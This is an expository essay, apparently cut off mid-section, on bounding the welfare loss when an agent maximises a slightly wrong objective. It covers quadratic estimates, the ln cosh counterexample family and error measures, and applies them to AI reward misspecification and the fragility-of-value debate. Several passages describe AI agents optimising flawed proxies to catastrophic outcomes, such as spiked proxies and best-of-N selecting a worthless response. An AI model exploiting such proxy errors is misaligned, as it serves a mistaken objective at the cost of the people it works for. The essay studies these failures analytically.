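# When the cost of a wrong objective is really quadratic: guaranteed error bounds for the second-order welfare approximation

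## The quadratic estimate of what a wrong objective costs

In economics and optimisation theory, the second-order welfare approximation estimates how much value an agent loses by maximising an objective that differs slightly from the one that matters. The estimated loss grows with the square of the error in the objective, so halving the error reduces the estimated loss to a quarter.

Let x be the outcome, meaning one or more numbers that the agent controls, such as a price or the settings of a machine. The true objective U(x) measures actual welfare, and x* is the outcome that maximises it. The agent instead maximises a proxy objective V(x), and so chooses its maximiser, x̂. The objective error e(x) = V(x) − U(x) can vary with x, because a proxy can be right about some outcomes and badly wrong about others. The welfare loss is U(x*) − U(x̂), the true value that the agent gives up by maximising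 V. The error can change the agent's choice only through its slopes, so if e has the same value everywhere, however large, then x̂ = x* and the loss is zero.

Designers of AI systems train agents on objectives they know are imperfect, and they can rarely compute x* to measure the resulting loss. If the quadratic estimate is accurate, they can bound that loss using only a rough bound on the slope of the error. Otherwise, even a small error can lead to a large loss.

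### A parabola with a tilt

Suppose true welfare is U(x) = −x²/2, which peaks at x = 0, and the proxy adds a linear error ax, so V(x) = −x²/2 + ax. The proxy's slope, −x + a, is zero at x̂ = a, so the error moves the optimum by a. True welfare falls from 0 to −a²/2, a loss of a²/2.

When a = 0.1, the optimum moves by 0.1 and the loss is 0.005. Reducing a to 0.01 reduces the displacement tenfold, to 0.01, but the loss a hundredfold, to 0.00005, because the parabola is flat at its top. A sharper peak, U(x) = −kx²/2 with k above 1, reduces the displacement to a/k and the loss to a²/(2k).

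### Why the first-order term vanishes

The general case uses the gradient ∇U, which lists the slopes of U, one for each coordinate of x. It also uses the Hessian ∇²U, the table of second derivatives, which measure how fast those slopes change as x moves. The slopes fall at a peak, so for convenience we define the curvature matrix H as minus the Hessian of U at x*.

Now move away from x* by a small displacement d. Taylor's theorem gives

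U(x* + d) = U(x*) + ∇U(x*)ᵀd − ½ dᵀHd + terms of third order in d.

Suppose x* lies in the interior of the feasible set, so that the agent can step either way along any direction. If U had a non-zero slope at x*, one of those steps would raise welfare, and x* would not be the maximum. So ∇U(x*) = 0, and the first-order term drops out. The loss is then ½ dᵀHd plus the third-order terms. The envelope theorem in economics rests on the same reasoning, that a shift in the maximiser near an optimum has only a second-order effect on the value.

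To find d, look at the other optimum. The proxy has zero slope at x̂, which means ∇U(x̂) + ∇e(x̂) = 0. Write a for the gradient error ∇e(x̂). Then ∇U(x̂) = −a, exactly. The slope of U was zero at x* and has changed by roughly −Hd on the way to x̂, so Hd ≈ a and d ≈ H⁻¹a. Putting this into ½ dᵀHd gives the quadratic estimate:

Q = ½ aᵀH⁻¹a.

If U is quadratic and the error is linear, the derivation is exact. Spokoiny (2026) starts from this case in *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization*, where adding a linear term with slope A to a quadratic function with Hessian F moves the optimum by F⁻¹A and changes the optimal value by ½ AᵀF⁻¹A. (Spokoiny minimises where this problem maximises, which changes only some signs.) For any other U, the third-order terms remain. The usual description of the loss as "of order ‖a‖²" tells us how it behaves as the error shrinks towards zero, but not how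 large it is for an error of a particular size.

Because Q contains the inverse of U's curvature, a gradient error of a given size produces a larger estimated loss in directions where welfare is nearly flat. Suppose U has curvature 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and the gradient error has size 1. If the error points along the first direction, the optimum moves by 0.1 and Q is 0.05. If it points along the second, the optimum moves by 10 and Q is 5, because the agent moves much farther before the slope of U is large enough to offset the error. A Taylor expansion around x* is also least reliable in these flat directions.

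The optimum must also be interior. Suppose U(x) = −x on the interval from 0 to 1. The best outcome is x* = 0, at the edge, where the slope is −1. A linear error ax with a below 1 leaves the agent at 0, so there is no welfare loss. If a is slightly above 1, the agent moves to x = 1 and the loss is 1. No fixed multiple of a² gives both losses, and Q is undefined because the curvature of U is zero.

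### Second-order for the agent, first-order for everyone else

The best-known economic use of the flat-top argument comes from George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, who argued in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (1985) that nearly rational behaviour can matter to a whole economy. A firm that leaves its price slightly wrong is still near the top of its own profit curve, so it loses only a second-order amount and has little reason to correct the mistake. But the firm doesn't set its price to maximise output in the rest of the economy, so the same mistake can change that output to first order.

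Tabarrok's *Marginal Competition* (January 2026) gives a short proof of the same asymmetry for a monopolist. When a firm at its profit maximum moves its choice by Δ, it loses profit of order Δ², while social welfare changes by an amount of order Δ. In his example, buyers will pay 10 − q for the q-th unit, and each unit costs 2 to produce. Profit is 8q − q², which peaks at 16 when q = 4. If the firm sells 4.1 units instead, its profit falls by 0.01 and the total surplus of buyers and seller rises by 0.395. Tabarrok suggests that the same applies to social-media ranking, where the last increment of weight on predicted virality adds almost nothing to the platform's profit and may do the most harm, but he offers no data for that case.

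The monopolist is also an example of a wrong objective. Let U be total surplus, 8q − q²/2, and let the proxy V be profit. The objective error is then −q²/2, the negative of the buyers' surplus. Total surplus peaks at x* = 8 and profit at x̂ = 4. The slope of the error at x̂ is −4 and the curvature of U is 1, so Q = ½ × 16 = 8. Total surplus is 32 at x* and 24 at x̂, so the actual loss is also 8 and the estimate is exact.

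Using the slope of the error at x*, which is −8, would instead give an estimate of 32, four times too high. This is why a is defined at the proxy's optimum, the only point where the exact relation ∇U(x̂) = −a holds. The loss in this example is a quarter of all attainable surplus, so an exactly quadratic loss need not be small.

Akerlof and Yellen's first-order effects are consistent with Q. At x̂, true welfare still has slope −a, so a small step towards x* raises welfare in proportion to the step. Moving all the way to x* recovers the whole welfare loss, which Q estimates. Q is therefore small only if a is small relative to the curvature, which is not true of the monopolist's a.

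### The exact loss along a path of proxies

Q omits third-order terms, but the loss can be written exactly by adding the error gradually. Let x_t be the maximiser of the proxy U + te, which equals the blend (1 − t)U + tV. As t rises from 0 to 1, x_t moves from x_0 = x* to x_1 = x̂. If U and V are both strongly concave (their curvature stays above some positive constant in every direction), every blend is strongly concave too, and x_t moves smoothly.

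Write W(t) = U(x_t) + t e(x_t) for the highest value that the proxy reaches at stage t. As t rises, W changes for two reasons: the weight on e grows, and the maximiser moves. The second contributes nothing to first order, because x_t is an optimum. Hence

W′(t) = e(x_t).

This is the envelope formula, which holds under much weaker conditions than concavity. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that it holds for any set of options at every point where W is differentiable. Sinander (2022), in *The Converse Envelope Theorem*, added a converse, showing that the formula is equivalent to a first-order condition. In the smooth setting here, the accounting below therefore also works for an agent that merely follows a stationary point of the changing proxy, as long as it starts at x*.

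True welfare along the path is the proxy's value minus the part due to the error: U(x_t) = W(t) − tW′(t). Differentiate, and two terms cancel, leaving a rate of change of −tW″(t). Summing the decline over the whole path gives

loss = ∫₀¹ t W″(t) dt.

It remains to find W″(t), the rate at which e(x_t) rises as t grows. By the chain rule it is ∇eᵀ times the velocity of x_t. At every stage the maximiser satisfies ∇U(x_t) + t∇e(x_t) = 0, and differentiating this condition with respect to t gives the velocity as (−∇²(U + te))⁻¹∇e. Strong concavity enters at this step, since it ensures that the inverse exists. The result is

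loss = ∫₀¹ t ∇eᵀ (−∇²(U + te))⁻¹ ∇e dt,

with every derivative taken at x_t. For the monopolist, x_t = 8/(1 + t), the integrand is 64t/(1 + t)³, and the integral is 8, as before.

A curved error makes the integrand awkward, because the slope and the curvature of e both change along the way. When U is concave there is a shortcut. The function U(x) + aᵀx has slope ∇U(x̂) + a = 0 at x̂, so x̂ is its maximiser too. The actual error, whatever its shape elsewhere, therefore costs exactly as much as a linear error with slope a. Spokoiny uses the same device to reduce any smooth perturbation to a linear one. With the linear error in place of e, the path between the two optima may be a different one, but its endpoints are the same, and the formula becomes

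loss = ∫₀¹ t aᵀH(x_t)⁻¹a dt,

where H(x_t) is minus the Hessian of U at x_t. If the curvature of U is constant along the path, aᵀH⁻¹a comes outside the integral, ∫₀¹ t dt equals ½, and the loss is exactly Q. Any gap between the loss and Q comes from a change in the curvature of U between x* and x̂.

When curvature varies, the gap between the loss and Q can be arbitrarily large. Let U(x) = x − exp(x), which peaks at zero and has curvature exp(x), so it is flatter to the left of the peak than to the right. A linear error ax puts x_t at ln(1 + ta), where the curvature is 1 + ta. The integral for the loss is then a − ln(1 + a), while Q is a²/2. For a = 0.5, the loss is 0.095 and Q is 0.125. For a = −0.5, the optimum shifts to the flatter side and the loss rises to 0.193, but Q is still 0.125. As a approaches −1, the loss grows without limit while Q approaches one half.

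The integral is half of a weighted average of aᵀH(x_t)⁻¹a. The weights, 2t, increase toward the proxy's end of the path, so about half of the total weight lies beyond t = 0.71. The estimate can therefore also be calculated with the curvature at x̂ instead of x*. In the example, this gives 0.083 for a = 0.5, and the true loss lies between the two estimates.

The choice matters when applying a published theorem. Spokoiny's bounds on values describe the change in the perturbed function's own optimal value. With U as the original function and V as the perturbed one, they bound the proxy's gain, V(x̂) − V(x*), which in the example is 0.108 for a = 0.5 rather than 0.095. To bound the welfare loss, one has to swap the roles and treat U as a perturbation of V, so the estimate contains the curvature at x̂. Spokoiny does something similar for iterative optimisers, treating the current guess as the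 exact optimum of a tilted function and the real objective as the perturbed version.

The path formula also turns a bound on the change in curvature into a bound on the loss. If H(x_t) stays between (1 − δ)H and (1 + δ)H along the whole path, for some δ below 1, the loss lies between Q/(1 + δ) and Q/(1 − δ). For example, if the curvature varies by at most 10 per cent, the loss lies between 0.91Q and 1.11Q. The size of a is not enough to establish that 10 per cent limit, which also requires a bound on how fast the curvature of U changes and a proof that the path stays inside the region where that bound applies.

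## Why a loss of order e squared is not a guarantee

People often shorten the quadratic estimate to "the loss is of order e squared", written loss = O(e²). Because e is a function, its square makes sense only once we choose a number for its size. For a linear error with slope a, that number is ‖a‖, the length of a, and the full statement is:

there exist a constant C > 0 and a radius r > 0 such that the loss is at most C‖a‖² whenever ‖a‖ < r.

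Saying that the loss is of order e² leaves out both the constant C and the radius r within which the loss is at most Ce². The statement is true whether C = 1 works up to r = 10 or only up to r = one millionth.

In *Cursus asymptotiek*, his lecture notes on this kind of approximation, the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn (1957) described the O-symbol as a way to suppress information. We stop naming a number and say only that a suitable one exists. He illustrated what is lost with an imaginary conversation. A numerical analyst needs the value of a function f at x = 100, and a colleague offers him f(x) = 1/x + O(1/x²), from which he can conclude nothing about f(100). The best explicit bound the colleague can then prove allows an error of 20 per cent, and a computer calculation shows that the real error is 14 per cent. Some days later the analyst needs f(1000), which would take the computer a month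 to calculate, and this time the colleague's formula is good enough. The O-formula was correct both times, but the analyst needed the constants to know when he could use it.

Economists know the problem too. In *The Third Meaning of "First Order"*, Robert Waldmann (2005) recalls a class in which the professor, N. Gregory Mankiw, called a quadratic loss function arbitrary. Waldmann defended it with the Taylor argument. Mankiw replied that "there is no way of knowing how close is close enough" and drew a loss function of a different shape. Waldmann complains that economists nevertheless use "second order" to mean economically insignificant.

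A rigorous theorem can have the same limitation. Oleksii Mostovyi proves second-order envelope theorems for an investor whose preferences change slightly, and gives explicit formulas for the second-order coefficients. But these are asymptotic expansions, which describe the limit as the change shrinks to zero. A guarantee for a change of a particular size also requires an explicit bound on the remainder.

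The order statement is still informative. It is a theorem when U is smooth and concave, with an interior peak and positive curvature there in every direction. Dividing by ‖a‖ shows that the loss per unit of error is at most C‖a‖, which goes to zero with the error. The welfare loss therefore shrinks faster than the error and is not proportional to it.

### Three claims that need separate proofs

Someone who says that the loss is "about the error squared" may mean any of these:

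- (a) An upper bound: for a stated C and r, every error with ‖a‖ < r costs at most C‖a‖².
- (b) Two-sided accuracy: for a stated δ and r, the loss lies between (1 − δ)Q and (1 + δ)Q whenever ‖a‖ < r.
- (c) A nearby optimum: for a stated distance ρ and radius r, the proxy has a maximiser within ρ of x* whenever ‖a‖ < r.

A designer needs only (a) to show that a loss is tolerable, and even a bound ten times too high may be enough. To decide whether a better proxy is worth its price, the designer needs (b), because an estimate ten times too high would make the proxy look ten times as valuable as it is.

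The earlier example U(x) = x − exp(x) shows that Q can be a valid upper bound on the loss and still be a very poor estimate of it. With a positive linear error a, the loss a − ln(1 + a) never exceeds a²/2, so (a) holds with C = ½ for every positive a, and no radius is needed. But at a = 10 the loss is 7.6 and Q is 50.

Claims (a) and (b) both depend on part of (c), since the loss is defined only if a maximiser x̂ exists. But (c) alone doesn't limit the loss, because knowing that x̂ lies within ρ of x* helps only if we also know how far U can fall over that distance.

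### A family of peaks that look the same at the top

How small can the radius be? Consider the family

U_k(x) = −ln cosh(kx)/k², for k > 0,

where cosh y = (exp(y) + exp(−y))/2. For small y, ln cosh y is close to y²/2, and for large y it is close to |y| − ln 2. So U_k looks like the parabola −x²/2 near its peak at zero and like a straight slope farther out. The larger k is, the sooner the parabola ends.

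Every member of the family has curvature 1 and third derivative zero at the peak. A linear error ax therefore gives the same quadratic estimate, Q = a²/2, for every member, and for each one the ratio of the loss to Q tends to 1 as a shrinks.

We can also find the loss exactly. The slope of U_k is −tanh(kx)/k, so the proxy's optimum satisfies tanh(kx̂) = ka. Since cosh²y = 1/(1 − tanh²y), this gives

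loss = ln cosh(kx̂)/k² = −ln(1 − k²a²)/(2k²).

But tanh is always below 1, so the equation for x̂ has a solution only if a < 1/k. For k = 10 and positive a, the results are:

| Gradient error a | Optimum x̂ | Exact loss | Q | Loss ÷ Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0000503 | 0.00005 | 1.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.00144 | 0.00125 | 1.15 |
| 0.09 | 0.147 | 0.00830 | 0.00405 | 2.05 |
| 0.099 | 0.265 | 0.0196 | 0.0049 | 4.00 |
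| 0.1 | none | no finite limit | 0.005 | none |

At a = 0.1, the tilt is at least as steep as the true objective's slope everywhere, so the proxy keeps rising as x grows. An agent that keeps improving the proxy will increase x forever, and true welfare will fall without limit, even though Q is still 0.005.

The change is also abrupt. The loss doesn't reach ten times Q until a = 0.0999977, just short of the point where the optimum disappears. A designer who tested errors up to 0.09 would see the loss roughly double relative to the estimate, and might reasonably expect it to triple or quadruple at 0.11.

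The ratio of the loss to Q depends only on ka, so we can calculate a radius for each claim. The loss stays within 10 per cent of Q up to a = 0.42/k, which is claim (b) with δ = 0.1. It stays below a², or twice Q, up to a = 0.89/k, which is claim (a) with C = 1. An optimum exists up to a = 1/k. All three radii shrink towards zero as k grows. Someone who knows only that the curvature is 1 and the third derivative is zero can't tell k = 1 from k = 1,000, so they don't know whether the 10 per cent accuracy lasts until a = 0.42 or only until 0.00042.

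The order statement holds for each k, but not uniformly in k in de Bruijn's sense, which requires the same hidden constants C and r to work for every k. Here C = 1 works for every k, but no single r does.

### Why more derivatives at the peak don't help

The fourth derivative of U_k at the peak is 2k², so a fourth-order expansion would distinguish the members of this family, but higher-order expansions don't solve the problem in general. Take a smooth function that equals −x²/2 up to a distance ρ from the peak, and whose slope beyond that never gets steeper than 2ρ. All its derivatives at the peak are the same as the parabola's. Q is exact for the parabola at every a, but the modified function has no optimum once a reaches 2ρ, and we can make ρ as small as we like.

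So derivatives at x* alone never yield a radius. We need a bound that holds over a region. In the ln cosh family, the third derivative is zero at the peak but reaches 0.77k at a distance of 0.66/k from it. An upper bound on the third derivative over an interval around the peak would be enough to compute a radius.

De Bruijn advises going back through the proof of an O-formula and replacing each "there exists a number" with an actual number. He warns that the resulting constants are usually poor, perhaps a thousand times larger than necessary. A guaranteed radius obtained this way may therefore be much smaller than the range over which Q is accurate.

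### The argument over whether value is fragile

The missing radius matters in a dispute about AI. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) traces the idea that human value is "fragile" to a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, if a powerful agent optimises the world for an altered version of an accurate description of human values, the result will be worth little by the original values. The standard examples omit something completely. Omitting boredom, for instance, leads to a future that repeats one excellent experience forever.

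Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, doubts that almost any error in describing what is good would lose everything. She expects values learned by a machine from examples to be much closer to the truth than values written down by a person. She suggests that leaving out consciousness is like forgetting to mention nostrils when describing a face, a kind of mistake that a learned model of faces rarely makes. She also argues that people may be able to correct an AI system as its influence grows. If its values did become permanent, the future might still be wonderful, though not the best possible.

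The order statement supports Grace's point that a small enough error loses very little if the true objective is smooth and concave with a curved interior peak. Her hopeful ending, however, is a version of claim (a) for errors as large as those in learned values. The order statement can't establish that, and Grace doesn't say it does. She calls these "empirical questions about the scales of different effects" and writes that she has seen little analysis of them.

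Her comparison with faces doesn't establish (c) either, because a model can be right about most faces and still be badly wrong about the image it scores highest. One reader replied to her post that any maximiser would find and exploit "bugs" in its model of human morality, which amounts to predicting that x̂ will be far from x*. Grace's argument about correction doesn't depend on (c), because people who intervene in time can stop the agent before it reaches x̂.

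The usual examples don't show that value is fragile in the relevant sense either. Omitting boredom from an objective removes a whole term, so the slope of the error is as large as the slope of that term. An error that large could cause disaster even if the loss is quadratic for small errors. To show the relevant kind of fragility, one would have to show that the radius within which the quadratic approximation holds is smaller than the errors designers can realistically achieve.

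In the later discussion of Grace's post, one commenter proposed a model very close to Q. The commenter expands utility to second order around the best state of the world and looks at the curvature in each direction. If constraints let the agent move only in directions where utility is nearly flat, any reachable state near the best one is almost as good. If the agent can move in sharply curved directions, even small errors that push it that way can lose a lot of value.

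This is consistent with the earlier finding that losses are larger in flat directions, because the two statements hold different things fixed. A given displacement causes a larger loss in a sharply curved direction, whereas a given gradient error causes a larger loss in a flat one because the agent moves farther. Applying the commenter's version requires knowing how far the error moves the optimum, which is claim (c). It also requires (b), since the model treats the second-order expansion as the true utility. Both use the word "near" in place of the radius. The commenter says that the model has a long list of problems and offers it only as a picture of what a criterion might look like.

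*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short note from Cross and colleagues' group, Dovetail Research, concedes more to Grace's side. It begins with a one-bit change, a minus sign in front of the objective, that produces the worst possible outcome. It then grants that small changes usually have small effects. If something like a convex loss function (equivalently, a concave U) represents the values, a small change in the parameters moves the optimum and its value only slightly. The note nevertheless expresses the belief that a non-trivial fraction of the approximate values AI systems would actually acquire would lead to catastrophe, and that another non-trivial fraction would lead to good outcomes.

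The note's concession about convex losses is a continuity claim, which is weaker than O(e²) because it gives no rate. For example, U(x) = −x⁴/4 is concave with a single peak but has zero curvature there. A linear error ax moves the optimum to the cube root of a, and the loss is a^(4/3)/4. At a = 0.001, the agent moves by 0.1 and loses 0.000025, which is 25 times a². Halving the error divides the loss by only about 2.5. The ln cosh functions are also concave, and with k = 1,000 an error of 0.001 removes the optimum. Convexity makes the note's general point true for small enough changes, but estimating what fraction of approximate values is safe would require numbers for (a) and (c).

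Cross and colleagues have since proved that a proxy can pass a strict test and still be disastrous. They call a proxy catastrophic if expected human value always falls to its lowest possible level as optimisation power grows without limit. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. Its values match human values for three of the settings, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. For a continuous world, they suppose that developers sample states at random and limit how often the proxy differs from human values by more than some tolerance. However strict the limits, a catastrophic proxy can pass. They prove this by adding a thin spike to the proxy at the state that humans value least, so random samples almost never hit the error, but the maximiser chooses that state.

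The theorem doesn't contradict the order statement. An error can be rare and still have a steep slope, and here (c) fails because the proxy is highest at the worst possible state. The theorem also shows only that such proxies exist. A companion post, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, says that the spiked proxy isn't particularly natural and that the result gives no probability that training would produce one. According to the post, tightening a limit on the error at every state, rather than just most states, does exclude the worst proxies, but guaranteeing such a limit probably isn't feasible.

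## Choosing how to measure the objective error

The length of its slope is an obvious measure of a linear error, but a general error e(x) has no such obvious size. Someone who says that the loss is "about the error squared" could be squaring any of these numbers:

- the largest value error, δ = sup|e|, which is the most by which the proxy misstates the welfare of any outcome;
- the gradient error, ‖a‖, which is the steepness of the error at the proxy's optimum;
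- the curvature-weighted gradient error, (aᵀH⁻¹a)^½, in which the same slope counts for more where welfare is nearly flat.

Near a smooth, curved, interior peak, the claim is true of both gradient measures. It is false of the value error.

### Value error gives only a linear bound

The proxy's optimum scores at least as high on V as x* does, so V(x*) − V(x̂) ≤ 0. Writing U as V − e then gives

U(x*) − U(x̂) = [V(x*) − V(x̂)] + [e(x̂) − e(x*)] ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*) ≤ 2δ.

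The 2δ bound does not require smoothness, concavity or an interior optimum, and it holds for errors of any size. But it is only linear in δ, and it cannot be improved to a multiple of δ².

To see why, take U(x) = −x²/2 and δ = 0.01. Let the error be −0.01 for x between −0.15 and 0.15, and zero farther out, except for a narrow bump that rises to +0.01 at x = 0.199. Smoothing the corners changes nothing important. The proxy is at most −0.01 inside that interval and below −0.011 outside both the interval and the bump. It reaches its maximum at the top of the bump, where it equals −0.0198 + 0.01 = −0.0098. The agent therefore chooses x = 0.199 and loses 0.0198, which is almost 2δ and 198 times δ².

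The dip has to be wide, because otherwise the agent would settle just outside it, close to the true optimum. Without the dip, the bump could attract the agent only from about x = 0.14, with a loss of about δ.

The same construction works for any smaller δ, with the bump just below x = 2√δ. The loss is then about 2δ, which is 20,000 times δ² when δ = 0.0001, so no constant C makes Cδ² an upper bound on the loss.

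The quadratic estimate still equals the loss exactly here. The slope of the error at x̂ is a = 0.199, so Q = a²/2 = 0.0198. With a value error of δ, the slope at the proxy's optimum can be as large as about 2√δ, and the square of that slope is proportional to δ.

The 2δ bound also assumes that the agent finds the highest point of V, but an agent that only moves uphill may stop at a lower peak. Suppose we add the ripple 0.001 sin(1000x) to the same U. The value error never exceeds 0.001, so a true maximiser loses at most 0.002. But the ripple's slope reaches 1, which creates false peaks as far out as x = 1. An agent that climbs from x = 1 stops at the first of them, near x = 0.999, and loses 0.499. The slope of the error there is also 0.999, so Q again gives the correct loss.

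### Limiting how sharply the error bends

Both examples use an error that bends very sharply. Suppose instead that the second derivative of e never exceeds K in size. The Landau–Kolmogorov inequality, which Edmund Landau first proved for this case, then limits the slope everywhere on the line:

|e′|² ≤ 2δK.

If the slope of the error is s at some point, it can't fall to zero within a distance s/K on either side, so the error changes by at least s²/K across both sides. The error can't change by more than 2δ, so s² ≤ 2δK. If there is room on only one side of the point because x̂ is close to the end of the feasible range, the bound is s² ≤ 4δK instead.

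When the curvature of U is at least m everywhere, the path formula for the loss gives at most a²/(2m). Combining the two bounds:

loss ≤ δK/m.

In several dimensions, the same argument applies along the line through x̂ in the direction of a. Unlike the 2δ bound, this bound also covers an agent that stops at a false peak. But it improves on 2δ only if K is below 2m, and it is still linear in δ.

The loss can still be linear in δ when the ripple is gentler. If m = 1, K = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and the error is a sine wave of height δ that is steepest at x̂, the proxy is now concave, with a single peak at x̂ = 0.071. The loss is 0.0025, half of the bound. If δ falls a hundredfold while K stays at 0.5, which requires a shorter wavelength, the loss also falls a hundredfold, to 0.000025, whereas a quadratic loss would fall ten-thousandfold.

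The value error does give a quadratic bound if the error shrinks without changing shape. If e = εg for a fixed smooth function g, then δ and K are both proportional to ε, so δK/m is proportional to ε². Textbook derivations usually assume this, but improving a proxy can change the error's shape. For example, more data may remove the broad errors in a learned objective and leave narrow ones, in which case δ falls but K doesn't.

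### Why the curvature-weighted measure is the natural one

The length ‖a‖ depends on the units of the outcome. Suppose an agent sets a temperature and a pressure, and the error has slope 3 per degree and 4 per bar, so ‖a‖ = 5. Measuring the pressure in millibars changes the second slope to 0.004 and reduces ‖a‖ to about 3, although the agent's behaviour is the same. With curvature 1 in both of the original units, aᵀH⁻¹a is 9 + 16 = 25. In millibars the second curvature is one millionth, so the second term is 0.004² divided by one millionth, which is still 16, and the total is still 25.

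This holds for any linear change of coordinates x = Ty. The slope becomes Tᵀa, the curvature matrix becomes TᵀHT, and T cancels from the product. The product is in units of welfare, and Q is half of it.

Unlike ‖a‖ alone, the weighted measure also distinguishes errors in flat directions from errors in sharply curved ones. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, an error in the flat direction causes a hundred times more loss than an equal error in the sharply curved one. For a quadratic U, the weighted error equals the distance the agent moves, weighted by curvature: dᵀHd = aᵀH⁻¹a. In Spokoiny's theorems for other functions, the weighted error is still the leading term, and the remaining terms depend on how much the curvature changes. When the curvature is taken at x̂ instead of x*, the weighted error is known in optimisation as the Newton decrement.

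The point at which the slope is measured also matters. For the monopolist, using the slope at x* in Q overstated the welfare loss fourfold. Spokoiny's theorem for a general smooth error does use the slope at the original optimum, which is −8 in that example, but pairs it with the curvature of the *perturbed* function, here profit, which is 2. The result, 64/(2 × 2) = 16, is the exact rise in the firm's profit as it moves from the social optimum to its own, not the welfare loss. Dividing the size of the slope at x* by the curvature of profit gives the size of the move, 8/2 = 4, which reduces surplus by ½ × 4² = 8.

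Using x̂ is also practical. Since ∇U(x̂) = −a, an evaluator can measure a by making small changes to what the agent does and observing true welfare, without knowing x* or the error anywhere else. In Tabarrok's example, selling 0.1 more units raised total surplus by 0.395, which implies a slope of 3.95 and an estimated loss of 7.8, close to the true 8. But the welfare measurements need to be precise. If each can be off by 0.01, a step of 0.1 leaves the slope uncertain by up to 0.2.

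### Errors that change no decision

Adding a constant to e does not change the welfare loss, but the constant counts in full towards δ. The proof of the 2δ bound uses only the difference e(x̂) − e(x*), so we can replace 2δ with the gap between the highest and lowest values of e.

For a language model the harmless constant can vary from prompt to prompt, because the model chooses only among answers to the prompt in front of it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, construct a case in which this misleads an evaluator completely. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, answer A is better than answer B by 0.125 for both of two prompts, but both answers to the first prompt are worth an extra 0.75. The data contain mostly B for the first prompt and mostly A for the second, so B looks better than it is. Two candidate reward models each ignore the prompt:

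| Model | Score for A | Score for B | Mean squared error | Largest error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 0.125 | 0 | 0.281 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reversed ranking | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 0.105 | 0.5625 | 0.125 |

The second model is more accurate by both measures of value error, but it picks the wrong answer every time. Ordinary regression on the rewards selects it with probability approaching 1 as the number of sampled prompts grows. Regression on the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt selects the first model, because the extra 0.75 cancels.

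### When learned rewards cost in proportion to their error

Removing harmless constants doesn't make the loss quadratic in the remaining value error. Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any method that learns a policy from a fixed set of rated answers. Their bound covers misspecification, where no reward function available to the learner matches the true one. In their construction, every available function scores the two answers to certain prompts equally, while the true reward of the rarer answer is higher or lower by δ. There are too many of these prompts for the learner to work out from the data whether the rarer answer to each is better or worse. For at least one choice of the true reward, the proof gives an expected loss of at least δ/8 from misspecification alone, in addition to the loss from limited data.

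The result covers every learner, including one that never fits a reward function. But the number of difficult prompts can grow with the dataset, so the theorem doesn't show that a learner would keep failing on one fixed problem as data accumulated. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) recounts an older bound with the same linear form, which Lattimore and colleagues proved in 2020 for linear bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards it models as linear. They showed that a loss proportional to the misspecification in every round is in general unavoidable, though their proof requires a large number of options.

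Neither result contradicts the quadratic estimate, because neither problem has a curved peak. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities that a policy assigns to the answers, so the best policy lies at an edge, just as U(x) = −x on an interval is largest at an endpoint. A small error can switch the choice from one answer to the other, and the agent then loses the whole difference in reward between them.

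A penalty can supply the missing curvature. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study learners that are penalized β per unit of KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy departs from its reference policy. In their upper bound for the one-step problem, misspecification contributes a term of order δ²/β per round, where δ is the largest reward error of the best available model. Here a value error does enter squared, because the agent chooses probabilities and the reward error on an answer is the slope of the objective error with respect to that answer's probability. Limiting every reward error therefore limits the gradient. As β approaches zero, the curvature disappears, δ²/β grows without limit, and 2δ becomes the better bound.

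### What an evaluator can observe

All of these bounds use either the largest value error or a slope. Evaluators more often have an average error over sampled outcomes, which doesn't bound either one, as Cross and colleagues showed with their spiked proxies. In Lee and colleagues' lower-bound construction, the largest error is ten times the root-mean-square error if the rarer answer appears once in 50 samples.

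Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a family of measures that connects the average to the maximum. With r the reward error on a randomly sampled response, and s a positive number that sets how much weight large errors receive, it is

(1/s) ln E[exp(s r²)].

As s approaches zero, this measure approaches the mean squared error, and as s grows, it rises towards the square of the largest error. Suppose the proxy gives the top score of 1 to a worthless response that has probability 1 in 10,000, and scores every other response correctly. The mean squared error is 0.0001, but the measure is 0.12 at s = 10 and 0.91 at s = 100, and it approaches 1 as s grows.

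Best-of-N sampling, the method they analyse, draws N responses and returns the one the proxy scores highest. The worthless response appears among the candidates about 1 per cent of the time with N = 100 and about 63 per cent of the time with N = 10,000. If no other response scores as high, the method returns it whenever it appears. The mean squared error is the same for both values of N, so an evaluator can't use it alone to predict how much a stronger optimiser will lose.

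The table assumes that U is smooth, with an interior optimum and curvature of at least m. The first two rows hold without these assumptions.

| Measure of error | What it supports | What an evaluator has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Average value error | No bound on the loss: it controls neither the slope nor the supremum | Proxy and true values on a sample of outcomes |
| Largest value error δ | Loss ≤ 2δ, if the agent finds the global maximum of V | A limit on the error at every outcome; a sample shows only that δ is at least some size |
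| δ, with the error's curvature at most K | Loss ≤ δK/m | The same limit, and a limit on how sharply the error bends |
| Gradient error ‖a‖ | Loss ≤ ‖a‖²/(2m) | True welfare for small changes around x̂, and m |
| Curvature-weighted error (aᵀH⁻¹a)^½ | Half its square is Q, which is exact if U is quadratic | The same small changes, and the curvature of U in each direction |

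## Showing that the optimum stays close, and bounding the loss by strong concavity

The bound loss ≤ ‖a‖²/(2m) requires the curvature of U to be at least m everywhere between x* and x̂, so you have to know roughly where x̂ is to use it. Even a very small error can put x̂ far from x*. It helps to check first whether x* lies inside the feasible set, whether U has another peak almost as high, and whether U is flat in some direction at x*.

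### An optimum on the boundary

Let U(x) = −x − x²/2, where x can't be negative. The best outcome is x* = 0, and the slope of U there is −1. A linear error ax turns the proxy into (a − 1)x − x²/2. Up to a = 1 the agent stays at zero and loses nothing. Beyond that it moves to a − 1 and loses

(a − 1) + (a − 1)²/2.

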